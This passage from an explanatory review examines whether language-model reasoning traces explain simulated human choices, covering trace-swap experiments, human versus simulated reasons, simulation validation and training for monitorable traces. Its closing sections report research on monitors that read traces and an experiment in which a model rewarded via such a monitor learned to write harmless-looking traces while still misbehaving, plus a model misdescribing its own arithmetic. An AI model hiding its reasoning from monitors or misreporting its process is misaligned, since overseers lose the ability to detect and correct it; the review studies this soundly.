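Reasoning models also show less spread than people in their everyday judgments. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked people and eight reasoning models how likely one event was to follow from another, such as heavy traffic after an accident on the highway. For each of 210 cases, they collected ratings from 25 to 30 people and 30 answers from each model. The models rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale, and their answers almost never varied as much as people's.

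### Training traces to predict people

All these models wrote traces that nobody had trained on human choices. Zhu and colleagues, who treat the trace as evidence about human psychology, rewarded theirs for predicting people accurately. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and used 13,102 gamble problems for training and 1,462 for testing. The prompt told the model to act as a psychological theorist, explain its reasoning and estimate what share of people would choose each option. For each problem, the model wrote 12 answers, and each earned a reward of

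*R* = 1 − |*q* − *p*|,

where *q* is the predicted share of people choosing Option B and *p* is the actual share. An answer whose shares didn't add up to 100% earned nothing. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely.

If 60% of people take the gamble over the $27 and the model predicts 50%, the reward is 0.9. A trace that reached 50% by citing risk aversion would earn the same reward as one that reached it by noting that many people pick whichever option usually pays more. Across many problems, the reward can still favour one theory, because the two make different predictions when the top prize rises to $1,000. It therefore gives the model some incentive to reason with theories that predict choices accurately, provided that its predictions follow from its reasons.

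Zhu and colleagues also trained two versions of the same model to give the shares directly, without a trace. One used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example texts. The other used the method behind Centaur, an earlier model of human choice, which scores the model only on the tokens that contain human data. The mean squared errors on the test problems were 0.0144 for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.0155 for the Centaur method and 0.0148 for the model that reasons, and none of the differences was statistically significant. An error of 0.0148 means that predictions were typically off by about 12 percentage points. Accurate prediction therefore didn't require a trace, so the value of the traces depends on what they explain.

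To test whether the traces affected the predictions, the researchers gave one model's trace to another. They removed the final prediction from each trace and had the receiving model supply its own. The table gives the mean squared error for each combination they tried.

| Source of the trace | Original model predicts | Model trained to reason predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0694 | 0.0695 |
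| Model trained to reason | 0.0212 | 0.0148 |
| Model with ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0785 | Not tested |
| Model with Centaur-style fine-tuning | 0.0728 | Not tested |

The error depended mostly on which model had written the trace. The original model gained 88% of the improvement from training when it was given the trained model's traces, and the trained model lost all of that improvement when it was given the original model's. This is much stronger evidence of a trace's influence than most experiments that edit traces have found. But the receiving model may partly have copied a conclusion, because Zhu and colleagues removed only the formatted prediction at the end of each trace, and the traces often stated a prediction in words before it.

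The two fine-tuned models could predict people's choices as well as the model trained to reason, but their traces did not help the original model. The fine-tuned models had learned something about human choice that didn't appear in the reasons they wrote when asked.

Zhu and colleagues also trained the model on invented choices whose cause they knew. In one data set, everyone always took the option with the higher expected value. The traces soon concentrated on calculating and comparing expected values, which supports the claim that they adapt to the data. But risk aversion still sometimes appeared in the traces, and was the second most frequently mentioned mechanism. Everyone in this data set takes the gamble over the $27, so dislike of risk played no part in the choices, even when a trace includes it as a reason. The researchers suggest that risk aversion appeared because they still prompted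 the model for a psychological theory of how people choose.

The imaginary people in a second data set followed an even simpler rule and tended to choose the option with fewer possible outcomes. The sure $27 has one outcome and the gamble has two, so two-thirds of them take the $27, and would do so even if the top prize were $1,000. The model learned to predict these choices almost perfectly, with an average reward of about 0.97. Complexity was the only real cause of the choices, but a researcher who counted the reasons in the model's traces would have ranked about five other causes above it. Mentions of complexity did become more common, but rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among the mechanisms.

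In the main result, expected value and risk aversion dominated the traces. Risk aversion may well influence people's choices between gambles, as decades of experiments suggest, but its frequency in the traces is weak evidence for that, because it was also frequent when nobody in the data was risk-averse. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training probably brings out theories the model already knows and is unlikely to produce a new one. The model's size matters too. When they repeated the training with a model of 2 billion parameters, its traces lacked the expected-value calculation and its error was 0.0526, more than three times that of the fine-tuned versions.

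Written reasons can improve predictions of human choices even when they aren't reasons anyone had. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the next action in 31,865 real sessions on Amazon's website. The records contained no reasons, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate one for each action, given the page and the action itself. Adding these reasons to the training data raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on the next action from 16.7% to 17.3%, and its score for predicting whether the session would end in a purchase from 26.9 to 33.9 out of 100. A small Llama model's accuracy on the next action rose from 9.3% to 15.8%. The reasons were post-hoc rationalizations by design, and Lu and colleagues say they are meant only to improve prediction, not to replicate shoppers' thoughts.

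### The same choice for different reasons

Even if a model and a person make the same choice, they may respond differently when the options change. In Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, the choice was between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. The researchers start from a theory in which a shopper buys the better product if

*α*_Q × (difference in quality) > *α*_P × (difference in price),

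where *α*_Q and *α*_P are the weights that the shopper gives to quality and price. According to the theory, context changes these weights. A shopper who thinks of a jar of jam as a treat pays more attention to quality and less to price than one who is replacing an empty jar.

Suppose the fancy jam's extra quality is worth 2 points and each extra euro subtracts 1 point. If the fancy jam costs €4 more, its net value is 2 − 4 = −2, and the shopper buys the standard jar. Now suppose the prompt describes the purchase as a treat. For one chooser, the weight on price falls to 0.25, which makes the net value 2 − 1 = 1. For another, the word "treat" adds 3 points to the fancier option, which also makes the net value 1. Both switch to the fancy jam. But if the price difference rises to €6, the first chooser still buys it (2 − 1.5 = 0.5) and the second doesn't (2 − 6 + 3 = −1). A shop that studied the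 wrong chooser could therefore set the wrong price, even though both choosers made the same choices when the difference was €4.

Sun and colleagues ran about 140,000 such trials on 12 models. They compared cues that suggest pleasure, such as buying a treat or paying with a gift card, with cues that suggest a routine purchase. Every model chose the better product more often with the pleasure cues, and the average model did so more than twice as often. This matches the direction of the effect in people. The researchers then varied price and quality and, for ten of the models, could estimate how strongly each affected the choice. The theory predicts that, in people, a pleasure cue weakens the response to price and strengthens the response to quality. Both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. In 12%, both responses changed in the opposite direction, and in the remaining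 62%, only one changed as predicted.

All of the models preferred lower prices and higher quality under both kinds of cue, so they weren't choosing at random. Traces did not reliably make them more human. In four Qwen models, reasoning did not reduce the effect of the cues on choices, and in two it increased the effect. Reasoning produced the predicted change in both weights for all four models only when the cue was practically an instruction about what to focus on. Results with the other cues were inconsistent.

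A trace could easily hide this mismatch. A model might write "This is a treat, so I care more about quality than price", which is what the theory would lead a reader to expect from a person, and it would probably choose the better jam. A researcher would have to change the price to find out whether the model had become less sensitive to it. Sun and colleagues had no human participants. They took the expected pattern from earlier consumer studies and from a theory that Shleifer helped to develop, so if the theory is wrong about people, the models may be closer to people than they appear.

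One of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues repeated shows a similar mismatch in how models interpret other people's behaviour. Customers decide whether to buy a product of unknown quality after seeing how long they would have to wait. If some of the other customers know the quality, a short wait suggests that the product is bad and a long wait suggests that it is good, just as diners may avoid an empty restaurant. When informed customers might be present, GPT-4's purchase rate at the shortest wait fell from 100% to 11.7%, as this reasoning predicts, but it avoided long waits in both conditions. DeepSeek's model bought almost every time at the shortest wait in both conditions, but its purchase rate at a three-week wait rose from 0.7% to 89.1% when informed customers might be present. Which model seems more human-like would therefore depend on the waits a study tested.

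### Human and simulated reasons in one test

Comparing reasons directly requires reasons that people wrote themselves. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* reports a test in which 94 women in India rated how likely they were to buy each of three proposed sunscreens and then wrote why. A language model that didn't see the ratings sorted the reasons into seven families, such as price, trust in the evidence and feel on the skin. Each family received +1 if the woman gave it as a reason to buy, −1 if she gave it as a reason not to buy and 0 if she didn't mention it.

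The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts the 1-to-5 rating from the woman's background, the product and her reasons. For women whose data had not been used to fit the model, including the reasons reduced the average prediction error from 0.863 points to 0.625. The reasons also improved predictions when the model already included how believable and how distinctive each woman had found the product.

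Next, they had a language model guess each woman's reasons from her background and the product description, and put the guesses into the same statistical model. They ran this version on 30 difficult cases:

| Reasons supplied | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
| Another woman's, assigned at random | 1.853 |
| Simulated by the language model | 2.276 |

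The simulated reasons were worse than no reasons. Only 21% of the reason families that the language model marked as active were ones the woman had used, and it marked roughly three times as many as she did. It tended to repeat the selling points in the product description. For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, but a simulated answer may list them as a reason to buy because the description presents them as an advantage.

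The comparison somewhat favors the women's own reasons. The women wrote them after giving their ratings and may have made some of them fit, which would help predict the ratings even if those reasons had not influenced them. The language model had to guess the reasons without knowing the ratings, and nobody could infer from a woman's age and city that she distrusts plant extracts. These differences explain why the women's own reasons led to better predictions, but not why the simulated reasons led to worse predictions than no reasons at all. The sample is small, the 30 cases were hard by design, and the study covers one product category.

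Kuric and colleagues found similar faults in GPT's answers when they compared them with people's answers to questions about their clicks. People mentioned options they had considered and rejected, things they had expected to find and earlier experiences. GPT's answers quoted labels exactly, praised the design in general terms and sometimes described events that could not have happened, such as a still image loading slowly. When a task mentioned a family making plans, some answers called the page family-friendly, although nothing on it was aimed at families. These answers came after the choice and aren't traces, but simulation studies often collect the same kind of explanation.

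### If people misreport their reasons too

A defender of simulated reasons can reply that people don't reliably explain their own decisions either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. They attributed their choice to the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

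In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they readily explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

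The parity argument starts from such results. Psychologists use people's stated reasons even though those reasons are flawed, so it seems unfair to reject a model's reasons for the same flaws. A simulated participant that misreports its reasons may even imitate a person better. The argument is sound for a study of what people *say*. A company that wants to know which complaints customers will write in a survey needs simulated complaints that match real ones, whether or not they explain anyone's behaviour. The argument is also a reason not to require a trace to list every cause, since no human report does.

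A trace doesn't necessarily reveal why people choose. One reason for caution is that psychologists trust human reports only under certain conditions. Ericsson and Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), argue that people can report the thoughts they are attending to, especially if they speak while working on a task and aren't asked to justify themselves. Reports become unreliable when people have to explain causes they never attended to, such as the effect of a stocking's position on which pair shoppers chose. A bus driver thinking aloud about a gamble might accurately report remembering an unpaid bill, but would be guessing if asked whether being a man made him take it.

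No equally well-tested guide exists for models, and the conditions that matter are probably different. A model's trace is most informative when the model couldn't have reached its answer without writing, as in a long calculation, while a person's report is most informative when the relevant thoughts were conscious. Conscious thoughts can be very short, and "I can't afford to lose" may have been everything the driver thought. A model can make that kind of judgment without writing it out.

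Most simulation prompts also ask for an explanation, which Ericsson and Simon advise against because it can change how people decide. Wilson and Schooler (1991) found that students who analysed their reasons for liking various jams gave ratings that agreed less with experts' ratings than those of students who only tasted the jams. Comparing a model that explains its choice with people who only choose therefore mixes the effect of explaining with the difference between models and people. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not collect every type of explanation from their human participants.

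The parity argument also assumes that people and models make similar mistakes. Both may leave the same factor out of their explanations but be influenced by it in different ways. In the hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues, models almost never mentioned a hotel's place in the list, just as the shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings. But the models favoured the first hotel, while the shoppers favoured the last pair. A simulation of the stocking experiment could therefore produce human-like explanations about quality and still get the effect of position backwards.

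Human reports are also more informative than the most striking experiments suggest. At their best, people have reported their attribute weights slightly more accurately than the models that Plunkett and colleagues trained to report theirs. In the sunscreen test, people's reasons improved the predictions while the model's worsened them, although both sets of reasons may have been incomplete.

When human and simulated reasons agree, it may be because both reflect shared beliefs about what usually affects a decision. Nisbett and Wilson found that people who had only heard about an experiment often named the same influences as those who had taken part, and concluded that both groups were drawing on such beliefs. Language models learn these beliefs from human writing. A model can therefore write that a bus driver with little in savings prefers a sure sum, and a real driver can say the same, without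 either statement being based on what produced the choice.

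## What a simulation study can claim from its agents' reasons, and how to test it

A match between simulated and human reasons isn't enough to show why people choose as they do. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang sets out what else a study would need.

### Three claims and four requirements

Wang separates three claims about a model. The weakest is that it predicts decisions, which a researcher can support by testing it on choices it hasn't seen. A stronger claim is that it generates rationales, meaning coherent and psychologically literate accounts of a choice. The evidence for this is the judgment of readers or experts. The strongest claim is that it explains decisions, which requires its account to track whatever generated, constrained or shaped the decision.

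Success at the two weaker claims doesn't establish the strongest. One program could correctly guess that the bus driver will take the sure $27 over the gamble, and another could then write that money is tight. Together they would supply a correct prediction and a sensible reason, but the reason would have no link to the driver's motives. Wang does give partial credit to a rationale that names a mechanism worth testing, counting it as a hypothesis.

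A study that claims to explain something has to name the target of its explanation, meaning what the explanation is supposed to be right about. Wang lists six kinds of target, and the table shows how they apply to the bus driver.

| Kind of target | Example | Evidence suited to it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The driver weighs losses more heavily than gains | Describe the same payoffs from a different starting point |
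| Rule | The driver picks whichever option usually pays more | Raise the top prize to $1,000 |
| Use of information | The driver overlooks the small chance of $92 | Track which numbers people look at, or hide one |
| Process | The driver checks the worst payoff first and stops there | Measure response times and the order of looking |
| Situation | Time pressure makes the driver cautious | Vary the time allowed |
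| Mix of people | Some drivers are cautious and others compare averages | Have the same people make many choices and look for types |

Without a target, a trace that mentions risk, attention and family duty could get credit for whichever of them later fits the data.

The study must also rule out weaker rationalizers, systems that would pass the same test without tracking the target. One might learn what the choice was and then write reasons for it, another might repeat familiar textbook theories, and a third might write whatever reasons judges find most convincing. A study only has to rule out the ones that its own design makes likely. In Xie and colleagues' trust game, that is a model that writes reasons to fit the sum it sends.

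The remaining requirements are to use evidence suited to the target and to limit the claim to the task, population and level of detail that the study tested. Wang sets no numerical threshold, because a measure that suits one target may be irrelevant to another. Without one, researchers could choose lenient tests, so they should name the rival accounts before they see the results.

### Loss sensitivity or risk aversion?

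Wang audits a typical study in which a model predicts choices between gambles and its rationales mention loss aversion, risk or expected value. The same audit applies to the bus driver. Suppose the trace reads "I would hate to end up with less than the $27 I could have had." This describes loss sensitivity, which means weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain, both measured from a reference point. A generally risk-averse driver would also take the $27, so the choice alone can't confirm the reason given in the trace.

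If the sure $27 is the reference point, the gamble offers a 10% chance of gaining $65 and a 90% chance of losing $2. Let *k* be the weight on losses. The gamble's value relative to the $27 is then

0.1 × 65 − *k* × 0.9 × 2 = 6.5 − 1.8*k*,

which is negative if *k* is above about 3.6. A driver with *k* = 4 takes the $27.

Wang suggests changing the reference point. The researcher could tell the driver that $92 is already theirs, but that they must either pay back $65 for certain or accept a 90% chance of paying back $67 and a 10% chance of paying back nothing. The final amounts are the same as before. A driver who cares only about final amounts still chooses the certain payment and keeps $27. For a loss-sensitive driver who now measures from $92, the certain payment counts as a loss of 65*k* and the gamble as an average loss of 0.9 × 67*k* = 60.3*k*, so the driver gambles. Raising the top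 prize to $1,000 separates two further accounts:

| Chooser | Original problem | Repayments out of $92 | Top prize of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, with utility −1/*x* | $27 | $27 | Gamble |
| Loss-sensitive, with *k* = 4 | $27 | Gamble | Gamble |
| Picks what usually pays more | $27 | $27 | $27 |
| Compares expected values | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |

The test assumes that the driver accepts the $92 as their own. A driver who still thinks of $27 as the normal outcome won't switch, however much they dislike losses.

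A switch would support loss sensitivity as an explanation of the choices, but a narrator could still have written the trace after the choice of $27. To test this, the researcher can collect traces from many agents on the original problem only and have a reader predict from each trace whether that agent will switch in the repayment version. The reader then does the same with reasons written by a second model that knew only the persona and the choice. If the reader predicts no better from the agents' own traces, those traces contain nothing about loss sensitivity that a narrator couldn't have supplied.

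Textbook knowledge is another possible explanation, because the reversal of choices between gains and losses is a famous result that a model may reproduce from its training data. The result may also not hold for people, since Ge and colleagues found that presenting gains as losses affected chat models much more than people. The study therefore needs to give real drivers both versions too. If only the agents switch, loss sensitivity explains their choices but not those of real drivers.

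### When a prediction or a useful reason is enough

Some researchers regard accurate prediction as a central scientific achievement, and would rather have an accurate model that nobody understands than a less accurate theory. Wang doesn't object to this as long as they don't call the prediction an explanation. For example, a company that wants to know how many drivers will take the $27 doesn't need to know their reasons.

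Good predictions can still mislead a study that compares groups. Suppose 70% of drivers with little in savings take the $27, compared with 50% of those with plenty, and a model predicts 75% and 45%. Its errors are small and cancel on average if the groups are equal in size, but the predicted difference is 30 points and the real one is 20. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimates go wrong in this way when a model's errors are correlated with the variable under study. It cites a demonstration in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy. A regression on those labels had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

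For studies that test a hypothesis, Hullman and colleagues recommend keeping a human sample and using it to correct the model. One method estimates an average as

human average − *w* × (model's average for the same people − model's average for a larger set of personas).

Suppose 60% of 200 drivers take the $27. The model predicts 80% for those drivers and 84% for 10,000 more personas from the same population. With *w* = 1, the estimate is 60 − (80 − 84) = 64%. The model's 20-point overestimate cancels out, leaving the 4-point difference it predicts between the larger group and the sample. Researchers choose *w* to make the estimate as precise as possible, and setting *w* to 0 leaves the model out.

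The gain has been small so far. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. If both the drivers and the model gave reasons, the method could also correct the estimated share of people who would cite tight money as a reason, although that would still be an estimate only of what people say.

Hullman and colleagues say simulations can also generate hypotheses before a human study. Their example is the traces from Zhu and colleagues' model, which refer to psychological factors and so can suggest mechanisms for follow-up studies. This use requires much less of a trace, because a hypothesis can be worth testing even if the factor it names played no part in the model's own choice.

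Simulated experiments also produce false leads. In the replication of 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Suppose a model reached both figures and a researcher used it to screen 100 hypotheses, of which 10 were true. It would flag about 8 of the true ones and 75 of the false ones, so a flagged hypothesis would be no more likely to be true than one picked at random.

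Another view is that a reason is good enough if it helps someone understand or act. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) describes a university's emergency planners who worked with simulated evacuations for a year. The planners doubted the predictions, but noticing the simulation's mistakes reminded them of things they knew and hadn't written down, such as the need for wheelchair ramps. The simulation was useful because the planners could check it against their own experience. A reader who wants to learn from a trace why drivers avoid gambles can't check it this way.

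### Traces as partial evidence

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27).

One of their examples of a trace that isn't sufficient is the sum 36 + 59. Researchers who examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The hotel recommendations show why a trace isn't necessary either, since the choices alone were enough to estimate how much each attribute mattered.

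Part of the disagreement comes from how faithfulness is defined. Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful only if its reasoning is sound, its steps affect the answer and it includes all the relevant causes. By that standard, a trace that contains a miscalculation is unfaithful even if the model relied on the miscalculation, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg's definition would count it as faithful. But Barez and colleagues don't apply the last requirement strictly, and accept that a trace can give useful insight without matching the internal computation step by step.

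Other researchers value traces as partial evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that in practical settings, monitors that read traces detect misbehaviour better than those that see only actions, and that leading models are "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". This is compatible with Barez and colleagues, who want additional checks but don't ask anyone to stop reading traces.

Traces that omit some reasons are less useful to a simulation study than to a safety monitor, because a researcher who counts reasons needs the omissions to be random. The experiments on hints and loan applications suggest that they aren't. So although a trace can be decent evidence that tight money mattered in a particular run, the share of traces that mention tight money is a poor estimate of how often it mattered.

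### When many agents interact

Even if every agent's reasons are faithful, they may not explain the outcome of a group simulation. Suppose ten residents give their opinions on a new bus lane, one after another. Three always support it, three always oppose it, and four side with the majority of the opinions they have heard. The result is 7 to 3 in favour if the supporters speak first and the opponents last, and 7 to 3 against if the supporters and opponents swap places. In both cases, each of the four followers can truthfully write "most people I have heard from think so". The outcome depends on the speaking order, which the researcher's software sets.

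Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, make this point with a formal description of a simulator. At each time step, a visibility rule determines what each agent observes, and a scheduler picks which agents act. Each active agent *i* then draws an action

*a*ᵢ ~ *P*ᵢ(· | *o*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ),

where *o*ᵢ is what the agent observed and *m*ᵢ is its memory and beliefs. Finally, a transition rule updates the environment and the network. A trace can explain only the draw of *a*ᵢ. The visibility rule, the scheduler, the transition rule and the starting conditions all affect the group's result, and researchers often leave them implicit in the prompt or the code.

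The starting conditions include what each agent knows. If a researcher announces a new policy by adding it to every agent's prompt, all the agents learn of it at once, whereas many people in a real population would hear about it late or never. Even if the agents' reasons for reacting were all realistic, the speed of the reaction would be an artefact of how the policy was announced.

Li and Tao therefore conclude that a plausible transcript doesn't validate the mechanism behind a group outcome. They propose varying one part of the simulator at a time. If a mechanism is supposed to matter, such as the feed on a social media platform, changing it should move the outcome in a stable and sensible direction. The outcome should not depend on the random seed or on a paraphrase of the prompt. They also want researchers to report the spread of results over many runs instead of a few selected stories.

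Current practice is far from this. Zhao and colleagues cite a review in which 22 of 35 studies relied mainly on believability, meaning that people or language models judged whether the behaviour seemed realistic. They also find that papers often base claims about group behaviour on evidence that individual agents work well, for example that they remember facts.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish such claims by grading simulations on a scale from 0 to 3. A level 0 simulation is a sandbox with no defined phenomenon to reproduce. A level 1 simulation reproduces a defined pattern, such as opinions on a platform splitting into two clusters. Level 2 adds a hypothesis about the cause and a statement of which part of the simulation represents which part of the world. Level 3 adds evidence that could have contradicted the hypothesis, such as a test of whether the split shrinks when the feed stops promoting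 popular posts. Believable transcripts can get a simulation only to level 1. A simulation can reach level 3 with weak evidence, because any relevant evidence counts and, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the scale doesn't yet grade its quality.

The ten residents are a counterexample to the reply that group behaviour will be accurate once the individual agents are realistic enough. Nothing about the residents changed between the two results.

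### Agents with explicit beliefs

Another response to unreliable traces is to stop relying on free text. *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that store their beliefs as a graph. A language model interviews a real person about why they hold a view and converts the answers into concepts joined by arrows from cause to effect. The simulation then calculates how a change to one belief affects the others.

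In their example, a resident talks about surveillance cameras. The researchers set "transparency" to high, as if the city had begun to explain how it uses the footage. The probability that the resident is concerned about privacy falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability of opposition falls from 0.7 to 0.2. Readers can see which arrows produced the change. The paper is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative and not tested on real respondents.

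Such a design would solve the faithfulness problem for the agent, provided that the graph computes the decision. If a language model only reads the graph and then writes an answer, the prompt can still influence the answer directly, as it can with an ordinary trace.

Whether the graph describes the person is a harder question, and the answer depends on the interview and the conversion. The interview collects people's own accounts of their reasons, which have all the usual limits of such accounts. The conversion adds further errors. In the surveillance example, the interviewer asks how surveillance affects safety, and the resident answers that it can reduce crime by aiding investigations "with more transparency". The resulting chain goes from transparency to crime to safety and leaves out surveillance. Li and colleagues would also infer the strength of a belief partly from how much the respondent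 emphasises it, but people can stress a consideration that has little effect on their decisions.

Moving the problem still has some value. Li and Tao argue that a simulator without explicit structure hides its assumptions in prompts and interfaces. An arrow in a graph is an assumption that a researcher can test, for example by telling the same residents that the city now publishes its camera policy and checking whether opposition falls by 50 points.

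### A checking procedure

A researcher who wants to use agents' reasons can run five checks, starting with the cheapest.

| Check | What a good result licenses | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for reasons and then a labelled decision, and compare the label with the recorded action | The recorded choice is the one the agent stated | Repair the format before interpreting anything |
| Vary one attribute of the persona, or the order of the options, over many runs | The factor moves the choice by a known amount, and the traces disclose it | If the choice moves and the traces omit the factor, they can't show which factors were irrelevant |
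| Swap traces between personas | A known share of the persona's effect passes through the written text | The reasons may be true, but writing them down didn't carry the effect |
| Read the traces of agents whose rule is known | Stated reasons can tell these rules apart in this model | Counts of reasons can't show which rule an agent follows |
| Give people the same choices, the same changes and the same questions | The explanation may apply to these people on this task | The claim concerns the model only |

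Researchers should keep the full trace as well as any summary, and record the exact version of the model. Zhao and colleagues warn that companies update their models without notice and add hidden instructions to them, so a later run may not reproduce an earlier one.

Comparing paired personas takes many runs. If 80% of male drivers take the $27, a study needs about 900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85% among female drivers, at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 runs of each, it would usually miss the difference. A study that reports "no difference" should therefore always state how large a difference it could have detected.

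The same method can check reasons that do appear in the traces. If most traces give tight money as the deciding reason, the researcher can change the prompt to give the driver ample savings and run it again. If the driver takes the $27 just as often, either tight money wasn't the reason for the choice or another reason was sufficient without it.

Before swapping traces, the researcher has to delete any sentence that states the choice. If a service hides the trace or doesn't let users edit it, the researcher can't run this check and so can't tell how much of an effect passed through the reasons.

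Researchers can test how well stated reasons reveal a decision rule by using agents whose rule is known. Suppose they fine-tune one group of agents to be loss-sensitive and an equally large group to be risk-averse, and a reader who doesn't know which is which labels their traces. The reader labels 90% of the loss-sensitive agents' traces as "fear of loss", but also 60% of the risk-averse agents'. An agent with that label then has a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% chance of being loss-sensitive, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Training the rule into the agents is a stricter test than writing it in the prompt, because an agent can copy a rule from its prompt into its trace.

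The comparison with people should cover both the choices and how they respond to changes. Explaining a choice can alter it, so half of the participants should explain their choices and half should only choose. A study that aims only to predict can go straight from the labelled decision to this comparison.

If the bus driver study passed every check, it could report that low savings made this model's agents more cautious about small gambles, that perhaps two-fifths of the effect passed through their written reasons, and that several hundred real drivers responded to the same changes in the same way. It couldn't claim that the model explains how people handle money. A study that collected only choices and plausible traces could offer the reasons as hypotheses, and could report its predictions if it had tested them on people.

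### Training models to write more informative traces

Instead of only testing traces, developers can try to improve them. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that increases the *mutual information* between the trace and the output. Mutual information measures how much reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(trace; decision) = *H*(decision) − *H*(decision | trace),

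where *H* is uncertainty in bits. Take the driver who writes a cautious trace 80% of the time and then takes the $27 in 95% of runs, but in only 30% of runs after a bold trace. Before reading the trace, the uncertainty about the choice is 0.68 bits. Afterwards it averages 0.41 bits, so the mutual information is 0.27 bits. It would be zero if the choice ignored the trace, and 0.68 if the trace settled it.

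Anwar and colleagues tested this training stage on three models that had been deliberately trained to produce less informative traces. It restored most or all of the information a monitor could previously get from them. In models whose traces had not been degraded, it made unsafe behaviour easier to predict from the traces and increased the amount of reasoning that affected the outcome. Simulations lack labelled examples of good traces, but the method doesn't need them.

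However, mutual information doesn't distinguish a reason that causes a choice from one that only accompanies it. In the invented example where an internal trait produced both kind words and large gifts, the words and gifts shared 0.32 bits, although deleting the words would not have changed the gifts. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper on the approach, shows that monitoring requires some mutual information but that this isn't enough, because the reader may fail to extract or use what the trace contains.

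Results from related work are mixed. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tried three training methods on pairs of prompts with and without an intervention. Its two scores for how much a monitor could learn from the traces generally rose, but by varying amounts. The two scores could also lead to different conclusions on individual tasks. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that ordinary training on problems with checkable answers can also make traces more monitorable. In those models, higher monitorability often occurred when the answer attended less to the trace and more to the prompt, so a trace can apparently become a better guide to the answer even as the answer relies on it less.

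Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose a training target closer to what a simulation needs. They would take the factor described as decisive in a trace, change it in the prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the trace implies. A consistent pair scores 0 and an inconsistent one −1. Training would maximise this score together with the usual measure of good answers. If the driver cites tight money in its trace but still takes the $27 when the prompt gives it ample savings, the pair scores −1.

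Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy such a rule in useless ways, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. A simulated driver could write "I always take the sure sum" and then take it regardless of the persona. They also expect that consistency may reduce performance where flexibility helps. They argue that checking whether two answers fit together is easier than specifying the right answers, in reply to the objection that their proposal only moves the difficulty to writing the consistency rule. Their argument is plausible when the driver's reason is savings, but checking is harder for a reason such as "I have a bad feeling about this", which leaves unclear what should change the choice.

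Pres and colleagues distinguish between training that adjusts a model's descriptions to fit its behaviour and training that adjusts its behaviour to fit its descriptions. The difference matters for simulations because only the first leaves the simulated participant's choices unchanged. The second could make the simulated driver choose more consistently than real drivers do, so a researcher would have to compare its choices with human choices again after any such training.

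Rewarding traces for how they sound is even riskier. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers based part of a model's reward on a monitor that read its traces, and the model learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to misbehave. A developer who rewarded simulated participants for human-sounding reasons could get a milder version of this result, in which the reasons become more convincing but the process that produces the choices doesn't change.
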